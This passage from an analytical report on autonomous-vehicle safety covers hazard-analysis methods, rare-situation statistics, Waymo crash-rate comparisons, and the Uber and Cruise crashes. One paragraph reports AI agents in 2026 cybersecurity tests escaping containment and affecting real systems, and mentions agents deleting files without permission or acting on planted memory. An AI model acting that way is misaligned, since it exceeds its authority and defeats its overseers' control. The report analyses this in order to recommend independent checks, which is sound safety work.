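| The controller gives it in the wrong situation | The software brakes hard for an empty parked bus, with a lorry close behind |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The car stops beside the bus instead of behind it |
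| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The software releases the brakes while children are still crossing |

In the fourth step the analyst looks for reasons why each unsafe command might occur. The software might release the brakes too soon because a van blocks the camera's view of the stop arm. It might also do so when every part is working. Suppose the software cannot determine whether the bus is still loading and sends the question to the remote assistant. The assistant receives a single picture, taken between two flashes of the red lights and with the arm out of view, and answers that the bus is not loading. The software acts on the answer and the car drives on. The camera, the data link and the software have all met their specifications, and the assistant's answer was reasonable. An analyst who checked each part separately could easily miss this failure. With STPA, the analyst uses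 it to write a requirement, for example that the car must send several seconds of video.

Leveson and Thomas say that in comparisons STPA has found every cause that older methods found, and many more, at lower cost. But they developed the method, and their handbook refers readers to workshop presentations for details of the comparisons, so their claim of complete success needs independent support. The school-bus example does show why STPA would find causes that a list of parts leaves out. However, while an analyst can write "the software does not recognise the stop arm" in the fourth step, STPA cannot identify which of the countless images of a stop arm the network will fail to recognise.

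### Known and unknown situations

The car industry uses ISO 26262 for components that malfunction and a newer standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise without a fault. ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF, which concerns cars that work as designed but whose design is inadequate for the situation. For example, low sun may dazzle a camera, or a driver may misuse a function in a way the developers could have foreseen. The standard calls a situation that exposes such a weakness a triggering condition (Burton and McDermid, 2023, *Closing the gaps*).

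ISO 21448 sorts situations by whether the developers know about them and whether the car's behaviour in them is hazardous. A stopped bus on a clear day, which the car handles correctly, is known and not hazardous. If testers discover that low sun hides the bus's stop arm from the camera, that situation is known and hazardous, and the developers can add a sensor or exclude those hours from the operating domain. Situations that no one has thought of can also be harmless or hazardous. Under the standard, developers test to find the unknown hazardous ones so that they can address those too.

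Nobody can count the unknown hazardous situations directly, because a situation stops being unknown when somebody identifies it. Even if a car passes tests of 10,000 known situations, its developers can't tell from the results how many situations the tests omit. The standard calls for developers to argue that the remaining unknown triggering conditions are acceptably unlikely, but Burton and McDermid note that it gives no guidance on setting a numerical limit. They conclude that a complex system will always have some unknown triggering conditions, especially ones that depend on a combination of the surroundings and the car's own state. Developers therefore also have to build cars that can cope with unexpected situations, and Burton and McDermid say the standard does not address how to do this.

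### The arithmetic of rare situations

Unknown situations would matter little if there were only a few, but Koopman thinks there may be too many to fix one at a time. A numerical example illustrates his reasoning.

Suppose that there are 1,000 types of hazardous situation and that a car meets each type, on average, once in 100 million miles, so that it meets a hazardous situation of some type once in 100,000 miles. If engineers find and fix 100 types, they remove a tenth of the risk, and the average distance between hazardous situations rises only to about 111,000 miles. After 100 million miles of driving, the fleet will have had about 1,000 hazardous encounters, but about 368 of the 1,000 types will still be unknown to its engineers, because each type has a chance of e⁻¹, or about 37 per cent, of never having appeared.

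In reality the engineers would not know that there were 1,000 types, but they could estimate how much they were missing from the number of types that had appeared exactly once. Suppose that a car meets type i at an average rate of λᵢ per mile. After m miles, the chance that it has never met this type is e^(−λᵢm). First encounters with new types therefore occur at this rate per mile:

Σ λᵢe^(−λᵢm)

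The chance that the car has met type i exactly once is λᵢm × e^(−λᵢm), so the expected number of types met exactly once is m times the same sum. The engineers can therefore estimate the rate at which new types will appear by dividing the number of types seen once by the miles driven. Dividing by the total number of encounters instead gives the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next encounter will be of a new type. In the example, about 368 types have appeared once in about 1,000 encounters, so the estimate is 37 per cent, which is correct because 368 of the 1,000 equally common types have yet to appear. The derivation also holds when some types are much more common than others.

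*Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018), a set of slides for a NASA workshop, compares two imaginary worlds in which a car meets a dangerous surprise once in a million miles. One world has 100 types of surprise and the other has 100,000. The table adds the 1,000-type example and the Good–Turing estimate for each. The test distances differ so that each fleet has about 1,000 encounters.

| Types of situation | Average distance between encounters with one type | Test distance | Types never seen | Types seen once | Chance that the next encounter is new |
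|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 million miles | 1 billion miles | almost none | almost none | almost zero |
| 1,000 | 100 million miles | 100 million miles | about 368 | about 368 | 37% |
| 100,000 | 100 billion miles | 1 billion miles | about 99,000 | about 990 | 99% |

In the world with 100 types of failure, engineers see each type about ten times in a billion miles and can, with luck, fix them all. In the world with 100,000 types, they see only about 1 per cent of them over the same distance, and fixing those raises the distance between failures from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. Both fleets started with the same failure rate, so the engineers could not have distinguished the two worlds by counting failures per mile, but they could have done so by counting the types seen only once.

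The estimate depends on how engineers define a type of situation. If they treat every density of fog as a separate type, nearly every type will have appeared only once. They also have to keep recording situations the car has learned to handle, or each type will appear in the log only once. The estimate covers only encounters that somebody noticed, on the roads where the fleet drove.

Koopman does not show in his slides that real roads resemble the world with 100,000 types, and he put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution", the term for many individually rare events that together make up much of the risk. His arithmetic also assumes that each fix removes one type, but a rule that makes the car slow down for any object it cannot identify might handle thousands of types at once, including types no engineer has seen. How far fixes carry over to new situations therefore matters as much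 as how many situations there are, and this is hard to predict with learned components.

### How learned components go wrong

The gaps in a learned component's training data include unfamiliar combinations of familiar things. Koopman points out in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that a vehicle should respond differently to a pedestrian resting a hand on the post of a fixed stop sign and a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole, although the training data is likely to include plenty of people, poles and signs.

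Koopman's team found that one early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its developers had not trained it in rain or around construction sites. His 2018 slides show perception software missing a person next to a light pole and another in front of a dark vehicle. Koopman gives no rate for these failures, so the examples show that they exist but not how common they are. He also defines an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, and counts every mistake by a car without an equipment defect as one. An edge case therefore need not be rare on the road. For example, a person in shorts could be an edge case for a car trained only in winter.

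Unfamiliar inputs would be less dangerous if the car could detect when its labels were unreliable. A vision network usually gives each label a score, such as 0.99 for "parked lorry". Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, write that engineers should check whether such scores separate right answers from wrong ones and whether they are calibrated, meaning that labels with a score of 0.99 are right 99 per cent of the time. Even perfect calibration is not enough if it only holds on average. If a million objects get a score of 0.99 and 10,000 of them are rare, the network could mislabel every rare object and no others, and still be right 99 per cent of the time.

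Koopman considers machine learning prone to overconfidence in these situations, though he cites no measurement for this. He concludes that overconfidence can undermine the remote assistance that robotaxi companies use when the software cannot handle a situation. Koopman thinks remote assistance can work, provided that the car requests help when it needs it, the assistant understands the scene, there is enough time and control to resolve the problem, and the assistant makes few mistakes. If a network is wrong about a bus but has high confidence, the car does not request help, so the assistant cannot correct the error even if the other three conditions are met.

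When developers retrain a network to correct one error, they can introduce others. Pan and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Faddi and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, then attacked it with deliberately altered images and retrained it in response. Its accuracy could fall as well as recover during this process. Because the experiment used only small photographs and artificial attacks, it supports only the general point that more training can make a network temporarily worse. Retraining may also fail to correct the original error. Koopman suspects that this is more likely in "end-to-end" systems, in which a single network learns to drive from sensor data and engineers have no separate sign-reading part to repair. His speculation was prompted partly by a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help train Waymo's cars to stop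 for its buses.

Cars in a fleet that run the same network also share its errors. Human drivers make different mistakes, but a thousand of these cars can all misread a new road sign on the same morning. Shared errors weaken any safeguard that uses one copy of a network to check another. Pan and colleagues cite 2026 research that found that software agents built on the same model strongly tend to fail together.

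They also found clustering in the road-test records of four companies in California, which cover 479 disengagements between December 2017 and November 2019. If disengagements occurred independently at a steadily changing rate per mile, the variance of the monthly counts would roughly equal their expected value. The two were roughly equal for Cruise and Zoox, but the variance was about twice the expected value for Waymo and about three times for Pony AI. Shared software faults would produce this pattern, but so would a change of routes or of the cars in the fleet, and the records don't show which explanation is correct.

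Errors can spread within a single car too. In another study that Pan and colleagues summarise, researchers injected faults into a simulated car's object detection and the software that works out the car's position. Models that let an error in one module trigger errors in others fitted the results better than models that treated the modules separately. Leveson and Thomas say a part-by-part analysis misses this kind of interaction. The researchers created the initial faults themselves, so they did not measure how often such faults arise.

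### Adapting the old methods

In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) argue that existing safety processes can handle these problems if engineers add to them. They extend FMEA to the typical errors of learned components, such as wrong labels and missed objects. They also analyse how a system perceives its surroundings separately from how it makes decisions. If a car moves off after two seconds because it has mistaken a bus for a lorry, engineers need to improve its perception, but if it recognised the bus and still moved off then, they need to change the rule it followed.

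Pan and colleagues sort failures into four levels, and one incident can involve all of them. The first level covers technical components, such as a neural network that mislabels a bus. The second covers the operating loop, in which a system repeatedly senses, decides and acts. A car can fail at this level even if each of its outputs looks plausible, for example when it keeps retrying a blocked manoeuvre or asks for help too late. The third covers conduct, where the system does something it has no authority to do, such as driving on a road outside its operating domain. The fourth covers networks and governance, including errors that many systems share and weak oversight by the people responsible for those systems.

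Pan and colleagues' adapted FMEA lists failure modes by level, with the causes of each, the signals that would reveal it and the controls that would limit it. For a change in operating conditions, the causes include new sensors and new kinds of user, the signals include rising errors on a fixed set of test cases, and the controls include monitoring for change and switching to more cautious behaviour. For overconfidence, the signal is a high confidence score on a wrong answer, and the main control is to make the system abstain or refer the case to a person. Unlike a traditional FMEA, the summary table has no column for how likely each failure is. Pan and colleagues say that incident reports can help engineers classify causes but cannot provide failure rates, because they do not record how much the systems were used.

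The same framework covers software agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers and databases. An agent can give a correct answer and still fail, for instance by deleting a file without permission or by acting on false information an attacker planted in its memory. In 2026, several AI developers and evaluators reported that agents in cybersecurity tests had got past the barriers meant to contain them, or had used network access left open to them, and had affected real systems. Pan and colleagues place parts of these incidents at all four levels, from the discovery of a way out to inadequate oversight of the test. They recommend that engineers specify an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's but restrict its access as if it were untrusted software. An independent mechanism that the agent cannot switch off would check each action before it takes effect.

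Pan and colleagues answer the pessimists by arguing that reliability engineers can keep their methods if they redefine three terms. Under their definitions, failure includes unsafe conduct that happens to do no harm, such as passing a stopped bus when no child is in the road. A car that stops and requests help when it is uncertain counts as a success. Operating conditions include the software version, so evidence no longer counts after a relevant part of the software changes. Exposure can be measured in miles for a car, or in hours of work and number of tool uses for an agent.

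In the California records, accounting for miles driven changes how the companies compare. Waymo had the most disengagements, 224, and Zoox had 58, but Zoox had about seven times as many as Waymo per thousand miles. Disengagements per mile fell by about 7 per cent a month at Cruise and 14 per cent at Pony AI. Waymo's rate appeared to fall by 2 per cent a month, but once Pan and colleagues allowed for the clustering, they could not distinguish this from chance.

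This is good evidence that standard statistics can describe a learned system's failures once someone has defined and counted them, but not that the adapted FMEA finds failures nobody has thought of. Pan and colleagues do not test it against an older FMEA or against STPA. They acknowledge that most of the recent studies of software agents are preprints that use simulated tasks or faults the researchers built themselves. They consider better records of use and failure more urgent than another classification scheme. They also warn against combining disengagements with collisions, which are rarer and more severe and should be counted separately.

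## Do autonomous vehicles in service crash less often than human drivers?

The crash record of Waymo's driverless taxis is the strongest evidence against the claim that companies released these cars too early. By the end of June 2026, the cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. On its safety page, Waymo compares the cars with average human drivers driving the same distance on similar streets. Its figures imply about 1,024 injury crashes for the human drivers and 183 for Waymo, which is 82 per cent fewer.

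Waymo calculates these totals itself, but with peer-reviewed methods. The newest peer-reviewed paper on its fleet's crash rates, by Kusano, Scanlon and other Waymo researchers in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covers 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* gives the paper's main results as 85 per cent fewer suspected serious injuries, 92 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes and 96 per cent fewer crashes at intersections.

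Two other studies have not yet appeared in a journal. *Do time of day and day of week matter* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) extends Waymo's analysis to 127 million miles and adjusts for the hours at which its cars drive. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reports a separate count for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American car insurers fund. The count covers about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024.

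| Analysis | Outcome | Waymo's rate below the human rate by | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's safety page, 271.3 million miles | Any injury | 82% | 79–85% |
| | Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 82% | 77–85% |
| | Serious injury or death | 95% | 85–99% |
| Scanlon and colleagues, 127 million miles | Any injury | 82% | 77–88% |
| | Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 86% | 80–93% |
| | Serious injury or death | 90% | 78–100% |
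| Teoh and colleagues, 50 million miles | Any crash worth reporting to police | 68% | 60–75% |
| | Non-fatal injury | 81% | 68–89% |

The first three intervals come from a standard Poisson calculation that uses the crash counts implied by Waymo's totals and treats the human rate as exact. The serious-injury figure is based on three Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers.

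The improvement varies widely by type of crash. By Waymo's figures, its cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against about 404 for human drivers, and in 7 with pedestrians, against 93. But they were in 88 rear-end crashes, about half the human figure of 169. Teoh and colleagues offer a likely explanation. In their sample, Waymos ran into the car ahead in only two two-vehicle crashes, a rate 91 per cent below the human one. Other drivers ran into the back of Waymos in 13 crashes, a type that a driverless car has limited ability to prevent.

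### How researchers match the two records

A fair comparison must count the same kinds of crash for autonomous vehicles and human drivers. American rules long required Waymo to report any contact that caused damage, whereas human drivers seldom call the police about a scratched bumper. In 41 per cent of Waymo's reported collisions, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph. Waymo therefore focuses on injuries and airbag deployments, which appear more reliably in both its own reports and the records of human crashes.

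NHTSA estimates that even among injury crashes involving human drivers, 32 per cent are not reported to police. Waymo's researchers therefore divide the police count by 0.68, which turns every 100 recorded crashes into 147. They make no such correction for crashes that deploy airbags or cause serious injuries. Teoh and colleagues instead adjusted the count for automated cars and left the human figures unchanged. They read descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had no costly sensors and didn't belong to a well-known company. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22 per cent.

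Crash rates also depend on whether one counts crashes or crashed vehicles. If two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A company counts only its own cars and their miles, so its fleet's rate is comparable to the rate per driver. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, and only the second figure should be compared with Waymo's rate. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, find mismatched units in several earlier studies, including one by Cummings. They work for Waymo, but their arithmetic is correct.

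Finally, researchers have to compare robotaxis with human drivers on the same mix of roads. Suppose, with invented figures, that human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles in a city's centre and 2 in its suburbs, and do 90 per cent of their driving in the suburbs. Their citywide rate is 2.4. A robotaxi fleet that splits its miles equally between the two areas has a rate of 3, which is 25 per cent higher. But human drivers who split their miles the same way would have a rate of 4, so the fleet's rate is 25 per cent lower than theirs on the same mix of roads.

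Waymo's researchers make this adjustment using maps of crashes and traffic. They also leave out freeways and all human-driven vehicles except passenger vehicles. Their study of driving times suggests that the standard comparison is, if anything, biased against the company. Human crash rates peak between midnight and 4 a.m., and Scanlon and colleagues calculate that people who drove at Waymo's times and places would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the overall population.

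### Two human rates for one city

San Francisco shows how much these choices matter with real data:

| Injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% lower |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2022–2024 | 0.31 | 1.27 | 76% lower |

One estimate of the human crash rate is more than five times the other. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, because Waymo's researchers give more weight to the dense streets where its cars drive, while Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland. The two estimates of Waymo's own rate also differ, because the company counts every alleged injury, while Teoh and colleagues generally excluded cases in which someone complained of pain but left the scene.

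Waymo's higher rate is still 47 per cent below the lower human rate. That comparison is unfair to Waymo, because its rate includes minor injuries that only a robotaxi company would report, while the human rate covers crashes that reached the police. Waymo therefore has an advantage in San Francisco whichever benchmark is used, but 90 per cent is not a precise measurement of it.

### Objections and replies

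Waymo's employees produced most of this evidence, but the company publishes its crash list, mileage and benchmark data for others to check, and Teoh and colleagues reached a similar result by a different method. Their study is not fully independent of Waymo, because they had to rely on the mileage the company reports, and two of the three had earlier helped write a checklist for such comparisons with a group that included Waymo researchers.

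The correction for unreported injuries is a national estimate that may be wrong for a particular city. Without it, the human injury rate on Waymo's page would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would be 74 per cent lower than the human rate instead of 82 per cent lower. The airbag comparison uses no correction and also shows an 82 per cent reduction.

Robotaxis also travel empty between passengers, so there is sometimes nobody inside to be hurt in a crash. The car was empty in 31 of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues analysed. Of those 31 crashes, 81 per cent caused only property damage, compared with 55 per cent of the other 33. Empty cars therefore explain part of the fall in injuries, but they cannot explain the fall in airbag deployments, because Waymo's airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside.

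The average driver may not be the right standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Scanlon and colleagues cite an estimate by the researcher Noah Goodall that sober, rested, attentive and cautious drivers crash at two-thirds of the average rate. Compared with those drivers, Teoh and colleagues' 68 per cent reduction would shrink to about 53 per cent. Waymo compares its cars with the average because it wants to know what happens when they replace the driving people actually do. A sober parent deciding whether to drive a child home or call a robotaxi needs the comparison with careful drivers.

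Waymo also pools data from all its software versions, because splitting the miles by version would leave too few crashes to analyse. Its totals therefore cannot be used to tell whether the latest update made the cars slightly worse. The totals also exclude dangerous driving that involves no contact, such as passing a stopped school bus.

### What can the record show about deaths?

By early estimates, 39,345 people died on American roads in 2024, and Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year. At that rate, 271.3 million miles of average human driving would produce about 3.3 deaths.

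That estimate includes freeways and counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash, while a fleet's record includes every fatal crash involving one of its cars. Teoh and colleagues provide a closer comparison. In Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, human drivers were in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion non-freeway miles. At that rate, they would be in fatal crashes about six times over the distance Waymo drove. That figure may be too high for the streets Waymo uses, because the human data include motorcycles and fast suburban roads. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the study happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or lower, compared with 8 per cent of the human ones.

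Waymo's cars have been in at least one fatal crash. Arizona Daily Star's *Data* describes how a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo in September 2025, fell into the road and died after another car hit the rider and drove off. The crash has to count even if the Waymo did nothing wrong, because the human figures also include drivers who were not at fault. Waymo's "serious injury or worse" class, which includes deaths, contains about three crashes, so the number of fatal crashes is probably between one and three.

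If there was one fatal crash, human drivers who would normally have six over the same distance would have one or none only about 2 per cent of the time. If there were three, they would have three or fewer about 15 per cent of the time. If the proper expectation is nearer three than six, even a count as low as one would not be unusual for human drivers. Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough for a statistical finding on deaths and publishes no separate rate for them. Its mileage is now close to Kalra and Paddock's threshold of 275 million miles, but that figure assumes no deaths, and with one death the threshold rises to about 435 million.

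Fewer injuries do not guarantee fewer deaths, because some types of crash are more likely to kill. Scanlon and colleagues found that single-vehicle crashes, head-on crashes and crashes with pedestrians or cyclists made up a larger share of fatal crashes than of minor ones. Waymo's record is encouraging on single-vehicle and pedestrian injuries, which were 97 and 93 per cent lower than human drivers would have had. The evidence on head-on crashes is much weaker. Waymo's cars had 9 airbag deployments in these crashes and human drivers would have had about 13, a difference that chance could easily produce.

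Waymo's researchers have also reconstructed fatal human crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced the drivers with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. But the sample included only crashes that humans had caused, so it could not include a fatal mistake that only a machine would make.

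### Freeways, new cities and the moment of release

None of these comparisons covers freeways. Waymo says it has driven too few miles there, and in May 2026 it paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars handled construction sites. Results from ordinary streets will not easily apply to freeways, which have no intersections, where Waymo has improved most on human drivers. Human crash rates on freeways also vary widely by city. Scanlon and colleagues found 2.4 injury crashes per million freeway miles in Atlanta and 0.7 in Phoenix. A fleet with a rate of 1.5 would be well below the human rate in Atlanta but at more than twice the human rate in Phoenix.

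Early results from a new city can mislead in either direction. By the end of 2024, Waymo's cars in Austin had driven only 555,000 miles without a driver and had two reportable crashes, so Teoh and colleagues put their crash rate 3 per cent above the human one. Waymo has now driven 21 million miles there and reports 84 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. In Atlanta, the company lists a 100 per cent reduction in serious-injury crashes over 8.6 million miles, but average drivers would have had only about two such crashes over that distance, and there is about a 15 per cent chance they would have had none. The 87 per cent reduction in all injury crashes in Atlanta is much stronger evidence.

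Similar results in five cities are some reason to expect a good result in a sixth. They are little evidence about a city with regular snow, because none of the five gets much snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have a related reservation, because the cars in the data drove only on urban roads that had been mapped in advance.

Most of this record also came after the deployment decisions it now seems to justify. In 2020, the year Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix, its cars drove about 74,000 miles there without a human driver. On the company's current benchmark, an average Phoenix driver would have had about 0.14 injury crashes over that distance, so even a record of no injury crashes would have been almost no evidence that the cars were safer than human drivers. Waymo must have relied on other evidence to judge the cars ready. The later record suggests that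 this judgment was right, but it does not show how much Waymo knew at the time.

### Other fleets

Calculating a crash rate requires mileage data, and other American operators release little or none. No federal rule requires them to. Teoh and colleagues counted crashes that were, or may have been, worth reporting, and found 89 for Waymo, 50 for Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, and 10 for Zoox, which Amazon owns. These totals include trips with a human supervisor on board. Zoox's total could be low because its cars are very safe or because they drove very few miles, and it is impossible to tell which from the public data.

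Researchers can still examine what kinds of crash each company has. Teoh and colleagues judged Cruise's cars a likely or possible main contributor in 9 of 41 driverless crashes, and Waymo's in 10 of 64. Those shares are too close to distinguish the companies, and they don't measure how often either company's cars crashed. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) applies the same approach across operators and compares the mix of crash types with that of human drivers. But a type of crash can shrink as a share of the total because other types have grown. Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

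Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, too late for Teoh and colleagues' data, and began with an employee in the passenger seat to supervise the car. The crash record from those trips reflects both the software and the employee. If the employee stops the car just before it hits something, no crash is recorded, even though the software might have crashed on its own. To compare Tesla with Waymo, researchers would need crash reports they can read and separate mileage figures for trips without a supervisor. Teoh and colleagues found that companies had blacked out part of nearly every crash description they read, and some descriptions entirely. Without the description, an outsider often cannot tell whether a robotaxi reversed into a pole or stood still while someone hit it.

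The American reporting order does not cover Chinese fleets such as Baidu's Apollo Go. Calculating a comparable crash rate for them would require crash reports and mileage recorded under common definitions, and a benchmark for human drivers on the same streets. Waymo's American results cannot be used instead because the software, traffic and roads differ.

### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a Santa Monica elementary school. The child had minor injuries, stood up and walked to the pavement, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026). Waymo said that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact and that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation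 would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

A fleet average can't answer a question about one collision, so Waymo compares its car with an imaginary driver who is sober and already looking at the danger. The modeller keeps the recorded scene, replaces the car's response with a human one, and calculates the speed at contact. A rough version needs only the standard formula for braking, in which the square of the speed falls by twice the deceleration times the distance:

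v² = v₀² − 2ad

Suppose both drivers brake at 7 metres per second squared, an assumed but realistic figure for a hard stop. Slowing from 17 mph to 14 mph takes about 1.3 metres, and slowing to 6 mph takes about 3.6 metres. The Waymo would therefore have had to start braking about 2.3 metres earlier, which is 0.3 seconds at 17 mph. The claimed advantage is believable because it requires only a modestly faster reaction, but it is sensitive to small errors in the reaction time assumed for the human.

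The result depends even more on how fast the human was driving when the child appeared. If "the same situation" includes the same 17 mph, the model leaves out a driver who sees a school, other children and double-parked cars and slows down before anyone runs out. Suppose such a driver is doing 12 mph when the child appears at the same distance, and both human drivers take one second to react. The driver doing 17 mph covers 7.6 metres in that second and has 1.3 metres left for braking. The driver doing 12 mph covers 5.4 metres, has about 3.6 metres left and needs only 2.1 metres to brake, so the car stops before reaching the child.

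This shows that Waymo's figure concerns how its car reacted and leaves open whether the car should have approached more slowly. Peer review of the model can't answer that question, because the answer depends on what counts as careful driving outside a school. A typical driver might not have been going 12 mph, and many people drive past schools faster than 17 mph.

BGR reports in *A Waymo Driverless Car Hit A Child* that NHTSA's defects office is examining whether the car obeyed the speed limit and showed the caution expected in a school area. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate cars, opened a separate investigation. In July 2026, Teoh and colleagues described the Board's investigation as recently opened and cited no findings from it.

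## Could the failures behind past serious accidents have been foreseen?

Investigators can sometimes determine whether a company could have foreseen a particular crash, because they can read software logs and internal messages and question the staff. A crash rate can't show this. Investigators have documented in detail a 2018 crash involving an Uber test car, a 2023 crash involving a Cruise robotaxi, and the loss of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019. None of these systems is still in service in the form that failed.

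### Uber in Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software was travelling at about 45 mph in Tempe, Arizona, with one employee in the driver's seat to supervise it. At 9:58 p.m. it struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the software's decisions almost second by second:

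| Seconds before impact | Software's label for the woman | What the software predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary, or driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
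| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the software planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software recognised an emergency and held off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

The sensors detected the woman in good time, but the software never predicted that she would cross. It forecast an object's path by combining its past positions with a goal typical of its type, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Each time the software changed an object's label, it discarded the past positions. It gave objects labelled "other" no goal, so it treated them as stationary. It also did not give people away from a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road, although it could have predicted a crossing from their movement if it had kept labelling them as pedestrians.

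The discarded positions were enough to predict the collision. The NTSB's measurements imply that the woman was about 10 feet from the median when the radar first detected her and about 20 feet from it 1.7 seconds later, so she was walking at nearly 6 feet per second. At that speed, she would enter the car's lane about 1.6 seconds before the car reached her. The car was still 243 feet away at that second detection and needed only about 140 feet to stop, even within the software's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake.

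Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because they expected false alarms that would otherwise make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the supervisor time to take over, but the system did not alert the supervisor when the delay began. After the delay, the car braked if the permitted braking could still prevent a crash; otherwise it slowed gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact.

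Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving, because the two sets of radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's walk. Its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the others. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in the result, but Thatcham Research in Britain tested the same car model on a track, and it either avoided a dummy with a bicycle or slowed sharply before hitting it.

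The only remaining safeguard was the supervisor, who was streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing causes. Researchers had documented for decades that people who monitor a machine that rarely fails tend to stop watching it, which they call automation complacency. Uber had nevertheless removed the second employee from its cars about five months before the crash. It had caught 18 supervisors breaking its phone rules in under a year, yet managers seldom looked at the cabin videos unless someone had reported a problem. The test division had no safety department and no formal safety plan.

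Uber also knew to expect jaywalkers. Supervisors told investigators that they routinely met people crossing between junctions. Although Uber used motorised dummies to train them for this, it had not prepared its software for jaywalkers.

Uber stopped road tests after the Tempe crash and resumed them nine months later on a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph. The revised software kept an object's past positions when its label changed, allowed for people crossing the road anywhere and no longer delayed braking. Engineers changed the frequency of Uber's radars so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. Uber also put a second employee back in each car, fitted cameras that sounded a chime when the driver looked away, and set up a safety department. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, a car with the new software braked more than four seconds before the original impact and missed the woman.

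### Cruise in San Francisco, October 2023

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a woman in San Francisco entered a crosswalk against the signal and stopped in front of a Nissan. Its driver hit her without braking and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. Cruise (2024) later released a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. Cruise had hired both firms. Exponent timed the events from the moment the Cruise car touched the woman:

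| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane; after this moment, braking cannot prevent contact |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer right |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again to pull over |
| 5.8 | The software notices that one wheel is turning differently from the others and orders an immediate stop |
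| 8.8 | The car stops after dragging her about 20 feet |

Exponent concluded that a human driver would probably have hit the woman too, but that an attentive one would have known the car had hit something and remained stopped. After a collision, Cruise's software either stopped the car at once or, if it classed the collision as less severe, pulled over out of traffic. The choice depended partly on which side of the car had been hit, which the software calculated from the object's last tracked position. The woman was lying on the road, and the lidar sensors used for this tracking could detect only one raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it.

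Even then the car did not need to move, because it was already in the outermost lane. But its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software looked for a better place to stop. A fault tree would join the map error and the wrong inference about the impact with an AND gate, because the car would not have moved without both. It finally stopped partly by luck, because the software treated the odd wheel speed as a fault in the vehicle. The software never recognised that there was a person underneath, although a side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout.

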